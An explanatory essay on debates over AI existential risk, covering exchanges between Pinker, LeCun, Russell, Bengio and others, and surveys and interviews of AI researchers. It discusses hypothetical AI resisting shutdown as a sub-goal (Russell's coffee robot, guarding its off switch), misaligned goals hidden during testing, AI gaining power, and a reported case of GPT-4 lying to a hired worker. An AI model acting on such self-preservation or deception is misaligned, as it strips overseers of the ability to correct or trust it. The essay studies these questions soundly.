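Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, had been making a related objection since at least 2015, when he wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, a line Scientific American later quoted. He gives the full version in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and in an extract from it, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He addresses two stories in turn.

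Pinker calls one of the arguments he rejects the "Robopocalypse", in which a superintelligent machine dominates people because intelligent beings dominate less intelligent ones. He compares this to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. People who tell the story confuse intelligence with motivation, he argues, because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom would agree with that sentence, which is close to the orthogonality thesis that defenders use as a premise. But Pinker leaves out instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire to dominate. This half of his case is a good answer to the films, but it caricatures the full argument.

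The other story is the alignment problem, which Pinker does name. His examples are an AI that floods a town while controlling the water level behind a dam, the paperclips, and the microscopic smiley faces. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting". He says they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet "so moronic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains yet is "so imbecilic" that it misunderstands what people want.

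This argument is a reductio, and it would be fair if defenders accepted both premises. They reject the premise that the AI would be stupid, since Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't misunderstand anyone. The premise about untested AI is more accurate, but it leaves out the claim that a system with the wrong goal may behave well in tests.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, admired most of Steven Pinker's book and thought other dangers much more imminent than AI. But his *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* also points out that Pinker's arguments about AI contradict each other. If intelligence is a set of tools separable from motivation, then a machine could apply vast intelligence to a goal that looks insane to us, which Pinker says could not happen. Pinker had also argued that the physical world would hold a superintelligence back, since a machine that designs a faster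 chip still needs someone to manufacture it. Aaronson imagined a mammoth reasoning the same way about early humans, who were clever but small, and being right only in the short term.

Pinker's best objection still stands. He says that engineers develop AI incrementally, test it before using it and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. But Russell thinks the field's standard design is wrong, so his remark is about what AI researchers should do, while Pinker uses it as a reason to expect that they will do it. They might, but that depends on whether tests reveal that an AI has a bad goal while people can still correct it.

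### LeCun, Zador and the coffee robot

The clearest record of sceptics and defenders answering each other began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Scientific American published on 26 September 2019. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote it with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

LeCun and Zador argue that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because intelligence and dominance happened to be linked in primate evolution. Orangutans are intelligent but largely solitary, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. Among animals, they suggest, the wish to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. LeCun and Zador ask, "Why would a sentient AI want to take over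 the world?" and answer that it wouldn't. They do expect militaries to use AI as a weapon, and they worry about unemployment and inequality.

This is a persuasive reply to *The Terminator*, but it fails both parts of the test as a reply to Russell or Omohundro, because it adds sentience and a drive to dominate to their arguments and omits their premise about sub-goals. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds supplied that premise, writing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because shutdown would interfere with the goal. Russell added his toy model of the coffee robot, and Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of it.

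In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun begins his answer by fairly summarizing the coffee argument, including the point that self-preservation arises as a sub-goal. He had discussed the example in an earlier post that Yampolskiy quotes, so ignorance doesn't explain its absence from the article. "It's not that I don't understand it," he told Bengio, objecting to a *Vanity Fair* article in which Russell had complained that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun thought the argument was relevant only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to design superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

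He then gave five reasons for not worrying. Other participants contested three of them.

| LeCun's reason | Answer in the exchange |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee it has no more interest in survival, and people can turn it off | None, although the danger in Russell's model comes before delivery |
| Nobody would give a super-powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards | Russell: people already give powerful systems the wrong objectives |
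| Builders would include a way to add new terms to the objective later | Bengio: a system that surpasses people intellectually might foil their attempts to set its objective |
| Physics limits every machine, and a virus can kill a far more intelligent being | None |
| A second machine, specialised in neutralising the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources | Bengio, interpreting Russell: the defending machines would have weapons and could also be misaligned |

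Zador argued instead that killing people is risky for a robot, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, so it would rarely be the best way to get coffee. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in the model as he had defined it. Each was right about his own claim. Russell had shown that an incentive can exist without any emotion, while Zador was asking how often it would lead a real robot to violence. Zador also suggested that an omnipotent robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that researchers are trying to prevent that too.

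The more productive disagreement was about safeguards. LeCun said simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the bad behaviour, and compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Russell, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered, giving the example of software that maximises clicks on social media. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier.

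Each man thought this fact supported his side. Russell thought it proved that a large company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company noticing bad side effects and correcting them. He compared AI to early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts.

LeCun's position shifted somewhat during the exchange. He had called the safeguards simple, but later said that everyone agreed "designing good objectives is hard" and that there would be mistakes. He still argued that people can fix the mistakes, and more easily than they can reform a person or a corporation, because they can change a machine's objective directly. He wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that handlers could teach a machine to behave much as parents teach children. This is a proposal for building safe systems,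 unrelated to whether machines resemble the Terminator.

Bengio was sympathetic but raised a technical difficulty. LeCun had suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell another program's output, such as images, from real examples. Bengio replied that if the discriminator stops learning while the other program keeps optimising against it, that program tends to settle on a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. Any fixed discriminator has flaws that the program will find and exploit. He concluded that researchers had much more to learn about training machines in moral objectives, and he thought this was a reason to start.

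By the end of the exchange, LeCun thought he and Russell agreed that people cannot predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable and people must correct them when bad effects appear. He thought they also agreed that there should be an easy way to train minor parts of the objectives through interaction. They disagreed about the risk of inadvertently building a system with a bad objective that cannot be changed and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned values, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that as agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

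Russell made the stronger argument about incentives. LeCun left incentives out of his article, then conceded the point for systems with fixed objectives and no safeguards. Russell did not show that companies will be unable to correct such systems. LeCun gave reasons to expect correction, but no mechanism that would still work on a machine with a reason to prevent it. He also argued that the question was premature because essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers, he said, trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without regard to the objective. That argument is now out of date. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists coding agents and self-improvement among the field's recent advances.

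### Andreessen's toaster

Marc Andreessen, an investor who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the least qualified of these speakers on AI research and wrote the purest caricature. In a June 2023 essay on his firm's website, a16z, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that "it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that a machine "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

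The argument he answers requires AI to come alive, develop its own motives and decide to kill people. None of this is in the core argument, and he leaves out its premise that people fail to properly specify the objectives they give machines. Yampolskiy had replied to a similar objection two years earlier that the risk does not depend on whether machines have experiences. A chess program, for example, selects moves that help it win without being alive.

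Andreessen does say in passing that AI has no goals, which could be a serious position if he had argued for it on some ground other than that machines aren't alive. He makes a better point when he asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. A theory that predicts good behaviour from a safe system, and also good behaviour from a dangerous one that is biding its time, is difficult to test by watching behaviour. Defenders therefore need to say what other evidence would count. (Much of the rest of the essay questions the motives of people who warn about AI, which is a separate dispute.)

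By April 2026 Andreessen was making a more interesting objection. According to the podcast summary on his firm's website, he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change to come faster than it will, because they underestimate how messy a world of eight billion people is. This objection is about how fast AI will change society, and it doesn't rely on comparing AI to a toaster.

### The Munk Debate

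Two weeks after Andreessen's essay, LeCun and Bengio debated in Toronto whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark joined Bengio in favour, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun against. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published interviews with all four, recorded just before the debate.

LeCun told the interviewer that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. He said people couldn't yet imagine how to do it because nobody had invented the right kind of system, just as nobody in 1930 could have made a turbojet safe. This is a stronger form of Ng's point about productive work. LeCun also dismissed as science fiction the idea that someone will one day turn on a machine that instantly goes far beyond human intelligence. Some defenders have predicted something that abrupt, but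 the core argument doesn't require it. Refuting that prediction doesn't rule out a slower loss of control, so it is a weak man if he meant it to settle the debate.

His more substantial claims were close to his opponents'. He described large language models such as those behind ChatGPT as "intrinsically unsafe", and said that they would remain so even if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which he doubted it would. He bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He had a design in mind, but admitted that his team had not built it and did not know whether it would work. Shortly afterwards he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." His confidence therefore depended on an untested design and on developers adopting it. If developers could not make AI safe, he expected them not to build it, just as engineers had abandoned nuclear-powered cars.

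Mitchell, by contrast, said that existing systems are tools that people use and have no agency or desires. The argument doesn't need the word "desires", but her claim does more than misstate the argument, because it denies the premise that AI systems will pursue goals on their own. She refused to guess about AI in 500 years and thought that society's institutions and technologies would absorb shocks. The only scenario she found plausible was people using AI to do harm, and she doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity.

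Mitchell also found that the other side had exaggerated GPT-4's autonomy. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. She found that a person had been prompting the model throughout, had suggested using a hired worker, and had done all the typing. GPT-4 couldn't access the web.

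Tegmark replied to people who think only of rogue machines by pointing to deliberate misuse and gradual loss of control. He expected competition to drive the loss of control, because companies and governments that hand their decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't. LeCun responded to the concern about deliberate misuse by saying that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. His argument assumes that attack is no easier than defence. Bengio said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because people had achieved so little on climate change despite knowing about it for decades.

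LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the motion, but for conflicting reasons. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased in favour of the motion, tabulated the four debaters' positions. LeCun thought that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it too distant to take seriously. Von Wendt mistakenly listed Bengio's probability of existential risk as 10–50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

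The debate is the only one of these cases in which the effect on listeners was measured. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. The voting system failed on the night, so people voted later by email, and a change that small could easily be noise. The voters were also a Toronto audience, so the result isn't evidence about AI researchers.

### Goals or no goals

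By February 2026 LeCun and Bengio were disagreeing about a much more specific question, whether AI systems should have goals. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reproduces the opening of a comment, apparently LeCun's, on Bengio's remarks at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. It reports that Bengio said AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires.

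This restatement passes the test. Bengio has proposed building AI that explains and predicts instead of acting, because he expects capable agents to develop unwanted sub-goals. LeCun has argued since at least 2019 for the opposite remedy, systems that pursue objectives that include safeguards. The choice between these designs matters only if a machine's goals can make it dangerous, which LeCun accepted in 2019 for machines without safeguards.

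### The dismissals that recur

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) sorts the objections he meets when he explains the risk to technical audiences. Yampolskiy quotes the passage at length. Some people deny that there is a problem, some deflect it by saying that it is insoluble or that something else matters more, and some propose an instant solution. Ng's remark about Mars is a deflection, and Andreessen's toaster comparison is a denial. LeCun denied the problem in the article and later proposed solutions on Facebook. Russell allows that some such solutions come close to identifying the real problem.

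Russell also collected "instantly regrettable remarks" by AI researchers. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but haven't taken over the world. Another is that horses are stronger than people but nobody demands proof that horses are safe. A third is that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. The calculator remark leaves out the premise about systems that pursue goals, and the induction remark doesn't address the argument. But Yampolskiy reproduces the remarks without the speakers' names, so his readers can't check whether the originals were as bad as they sound.

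Yampolskiy's catalogue is much longer, with about three dozen objections grouped under priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group is the largest, with 13, and most of the cases here fit it easily. Pinker's self-refuting scenarios appear as "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes", and Mitchell's view resembles "AI Can be Just a Tool". LeCun's article matches the objection that drives for self-preservation have to be programmed in. Yampolskiy lists Ng's view under priorities, as "Too Far". These speakers most often object that machines lack the motives evolution gave people, and that competent engineers would not make such elementary mistakes. The first objection usually depends on a caricature, but the second can be stated without one, as LeCun did.

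One of Yampolskiy's categories, "Skeptics of Strawman", covers people who dismiss the risk because they misunderstood it or have seen only weak arguments for it. He gives no data on how many such people there are. He also says that it is difficult for a sharp mind to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. LeCun does not fit that claim well, since he could state the coffee argument accurately and still rejected its practical importance. *AI Risk Skepticism*, the follow-up survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), classifies scepticism by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it has no category for sceptics who are right.

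In his catalogue, Yampolskiy treats some sceptics much as they treat his side. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had published a long list of objections to fears of superintelligence, with names such as the argument from emus and the argument from Einstein's cat. Yampolskiy gives only the names, calling the arguments too weak to be worth describing.

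## What do surveys show about AI researchers' views of the risk?

Public statements by famous sceptics and worriers are a poor guide to what other AI researchers think. Two teams have surveyed thousands of researchers, and their main results seem to contradict each other. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a survey in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, thought it at least 10% likely that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in summer 2024 to name the single thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk.

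Both figures could be accurate. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. But the two teams also used different methods to reach different people, and neither reached many people at frontier labs.

### Who answered

The 2023 survey is part of a series run by AI Impacts. Katja Grace began the series in 2016 by cold-emailing AI scientists, 352 of whom replied, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. She repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the 2022 and 2023 results in October 2025. A team at University College London (UCL) ran the second survey and released its first results in spring 2025 and the paper on researchers' worries in March 2026.

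| Survey | Fieldwork | Who received it | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | Somewhat above 15% |
| AI Impacts 2022 | June to August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | 2022 authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
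| UCL | June to July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints posted since January 2020 | 4,260 | 7.6% |

The UCL sample is broader than the AI Impacts sample, which included only people who had recently published at a top venue for AI research. The UCL sample includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, although three-quarters of those who answered said their jobs mostly involve AI.

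The response rates in the table are not quite comparable. UCL's 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, about 5% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%, which is the figure Grace uses when she criticises the survey. AI Impacts also counts everyone who gave any answer, but 95% of them finished, so its rate for finished questionnaires is about 14%, nearly three times UCL's. AI Impacts paid participants $50, and UCL paid nothing.

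### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts asked every respondent to assume that somebody builds machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase very close in meaning to "existential risk".

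| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Number asked | Gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if the machines exist | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The answers about control are inconsistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people who were asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities. The gap is small enough that chance may explain part of it, but the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Anyone who quotes one of these percentages should also quote the question.

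The median estimate was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the other three, lower than the shares in the table might suggest. Most respondents (68%) were optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and more than half of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could accurately report either that most AI researchers expect AI to benefit humanity or that most see at least a 5% chance of disaster.

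Another survey found the same mixture of views. Bao and colleagues, whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, twice as many as the group that was simply positive.

ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers' timelines shortened sharply. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2060; in 2023 they gave the same chance for 2047. Yet the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median stayed at its 2016 level of 5%. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. A larger change came between 2016 and 2022, when the median chance of an *extremely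 good* outcome fell from 20% to 10%.

Other surveys have produced lower estimates. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences as the early AI Impacts waves, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. A safety regulator would not consider even a 0.38% chance of extinction negligible, though a computer scientist might. According to MIT Sloan, 272 international experts put catastrophic AI risks far above standard tolerability thresholds in a Delphi study, a method that usually lets panellists revise their answers after seeing the group's.

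### Which premises researchers accept

AI Impacts also asked about some of the argument's premises separately. One group of respondents read a summary of a 2014 text by Stuart Russell, who warned that a highly capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They were therefore judging the difficulty of specifying an objective as a leading defender of the argument describes it, not a caricature. In 2023, 54% of the group called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, which is a milder version of Andrew Ng's view that worrying about AI risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

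Respondents were more sceptical about AI systems seeking power. AI Impacts listed 11 traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems would have each one in 2043. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except "Take actions to attain power". Grace and colleagues note that this trait is central to a prominent argument that AI poses an extinction risk. The typical respondent, then, accepted the core argument's claim that objectives are hard to get right but had more doubts about instrumental convergence.

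The median survey respondent gave an "even chance" that an argument about recursive self-improvement is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

These answers suggest that many researchers had a more specific disagreement with the argument than the toaster comparison implies. They don't show whether respondents had thought about instrumental convergence before or were just reacting to a sinister-sounding phrase.

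### The single greatest worry

The UCL team deliberately did not ask for probabilities. The team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the value of the answers "lay not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about current perceptions of risk. The researchers received 3,718 answers to their open question about worries and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

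No worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%, just below privacy and inequality and just above needless use of AI. This low figure does not imply near-unanimous indifference to existential risk, because even the leading worry had only about three times as much support.

The figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team counted an answer about rogue AI and human extinction as existential risk, but put one about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not be aligned with our interests under "alignment and control" (4.0%), and one about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under "disempowerment" (1.0%). Since existential risk covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, many of these answers arguably belong together. One answer could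 fall into several categories, so the combined share of the three could be from 4.0% to 8.4%. Some people in the "malicious use" category may also have had something like an engineered pandemic in mind.

At the top of that range, existential risk would be about as common a concern as misinformation. But merging categories raises the totals for other concerns too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so even with the highest count for existential risk, far more researchers worried about how people will use AI than about AI acting by itself.

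### Why the two results are compatible

AI Impacts' own respondents provide the best evidence that the surveys agree. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They were most concerned about the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, which 86% said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth.

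Few of these researchers would probably have chosen extinction if AI Impacts had asked them to name a single worry, even though their sample gave extinction or something similar a median chance of 5% or 10%. The difference between 3% and 51% therefore comes mostly from the questions, since people chose among all their worries in one and estimated how likely a particular event was in the other.

This makes it hard to accept the UCL team's answer, "survey suggests not", to the question in the title of its article for Responsible AI UK. People may still want to guard against a risk that isn't their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues also take the answers to mean that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable,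 and only 24% disagreed.

AI Impacts' numbers are also easy to overinterpret. Only about 10% of its 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others may never have estimated the probability of extinction before the survey. An answer of 5% shows that they did not rule it out, but it doesn't show that they worry much about it or have an argument in mind.

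Expectations about AGI seem to have influenced what people worried about. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. Someone who expects the technology to stall can understand the argument about superintelligence and still have a reason to be relaxed about it, though the strength of that reason depends on how good the forecast is.

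### HAL, Skynet and the washing machine

Some of the UCL answers also directly indicate which version of the argument researchers have in mind. One respondent was not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", giving HAL 9000 and Skynet as examples, but about how people use much stupider AI for their own benefit. Another complained that people overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", when they should know roughly how it works, as they do with a washing machine. A third had no worries, answering "Nothing, it's just a software."

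The washing machine answer is an objection to the theory of evil machines, which Russell also rejects, so it doesn't count against his argument. The first respondent may be thinking of something closer to that argument. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills crew members after learning that they may disconnect it, so it is more like Russell's coffee robot than like Skynet. This respondent also doesn't call such a scenario impossible, and may just think that human misuse is more pressing. The third answer is too short to interpret, though it resembles Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is only mathematics and code.

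These quotations show that some researchers think of the film version when they consider the risk, but not how many do, because O'Donovan and colleagues print one illustrative answer for each category and did not count references to films.

In the UCL survey, more researchers worried most about other people's misconceptions than about extinction, with 5.4% naming the public's understanding of AI as their greatest worry and 5.1% naming hype. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. If so, a researcher could reasonably believe that most people who fear AI fear the wrong thing and still take Russell's description seriously, as a majority of another random group did in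 the same survey.

### The dispute over method

Critics have objected to the wording and funding of AI Impacts' survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Critics quoted in the article argue that focusing on existential risk distracts from present harms such as discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey, and both also support work on reducing AI risk.

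Grace answered the main complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be weird to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias for the funders' sake. This is a good reply to a charge of cheating, but it doesn't address the milder worry that funders and survey designers who care about extinction will ask about it, and that newspapers will then report the answers.

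She has better evidence against the suspicion that worried people were more willing to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and hardly anyone dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the overall figure was not produced by people with a strong interest in the subject.

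However, people who have barely considered a question are the most likely to give answers that depend on how it is asked. AI Impacts found large effects of this kind elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but did not expect all *occupations* to be automatable until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking about extinction from AI. Those graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower than the estimates of graduates who saw no examples. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their median estimate of 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers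 who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. The second point is more persuasive, since those researchers have presumably seen other examples of small probabilities. Giving AI researchers the lightning example would be an easy way to test whether it changes their estimates, but nobody appears to have done so.

Grace also concedes that her questions combine extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction. Headlines about extinction tend to omit this. She sees some evidence that literal extinction was a small part of the total, because several people wrote in about other disasters.

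O'Donovan and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that nobody should ask researchers for such forecasts. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. The first criticism is fair, and Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The second applies better to newspaper headlines than to the AI Impacts paper, which plots 800 individual answers side by side, ranging from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

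Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down. UCL's approach also has a drawback, because if a researcher's greatest worry is deepfakes, the data cannot show whether that person thinks the chance of extinction is zero or 20%.

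In return, Grace criticised UCL's low response rate, its opaque choice of whom to survey, and its exclusion of about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The March 2026 paper answers some of this by explaining how the team built its list of authors and stating that the analysis includes only people who finished the survey and clicked "yes" on the consent form. It also acknowledges that people interested in the questions were probably more likely to answer. But unlike AI Impacts, the team does not report comparing respondents with the people who ignored its emails.

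### Few answers from frontier labs

Neither team reports how many of its respondents worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In the UCL survey, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23% worked in government, the public sector or industry, which can mean any firm that employs AI researchers, so the share who worked at frontier labs is unknown.

AI Impacts probably undercounted industry researchers as well. Its team looked up public information on random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Both teams also built their lists from published papers, so they would have missed lab employees who don't publish.

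The surveys offer only limited evidence of how industry researchers' views differ from those of other researchers. In the UCL survey, people in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%). AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median estimate of existential risk was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. In these surveys, "industry" would include both an engineer at a supermarket chain and a researcher training a frontier model, and there is no reason to assume they think alike.

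### What has changed since

All these answers are now dated. When UCL's first results appeared, Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The AI Impacts survey is older still. In 2023, its respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI has since advanced in mathematics far faster than they expected.

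AI Impacts ran its next survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace said the results were "coming soon!", and a reader later prompted her about them. Even the 2024 answers would predate most of the progress that researchers have since had to take into account.

In the most recent sign of a shift, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower rate, while 27% chose the current rate and 39% chose a faster one.

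The two figures, about a third in 2023 and more than half three years later, are not directly comparable because the questions differed. The 2023 question concerned AI progress in general, did not offer the option of stopping, and told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption should have made slowing down more attractive, since it removed the common fear that rivals would carry on, but most respondents still did not choose it. Researchers may have changed their minds, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher. Telling which requires knowing who answered in 2026, and in particular how many of them work at the labs that would have to slow down.

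## What do researchers say in long interviews, inside the labs and outside them?

Surveys rarely show which argument a researcher had in mind when giving a number, but an interviewer can state an argument and ask what is wrong with it. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, did this with 97 AI researchers, most of them academics, in February and March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best interviews from inside the labs came three years later, when a team led by Severin Field talked to 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former frontier-lab staff.

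### Ninety-seven conversations in 2022

Gates sent cold emails to people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that the early AI Impacts surveys also drew on. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) explained that the first email did not mention risks from advanced AI, because mentioning them could have biased the sample. Gates instead asked about the benefits and risks of AI in general, and about the attitudes researchers would like their colleagues to have. Ninety-two interviewees came from the conference lists. Gates chose the other five, who were generally more senior, because their opinions about safety seemed particularly worth hearing.

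The project's web page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 interviewees as randomly selected, but usually fewer than 5% of the people Gates emailed agreed to talk. Gates thought this favoured "friendly, sociable people" who had time, wanted to help or wanted the payment. The sample is therefore a weaker guide to the whole field than AI Impacts' sample, although an interest in extinction probably didn't prompt people to reply.

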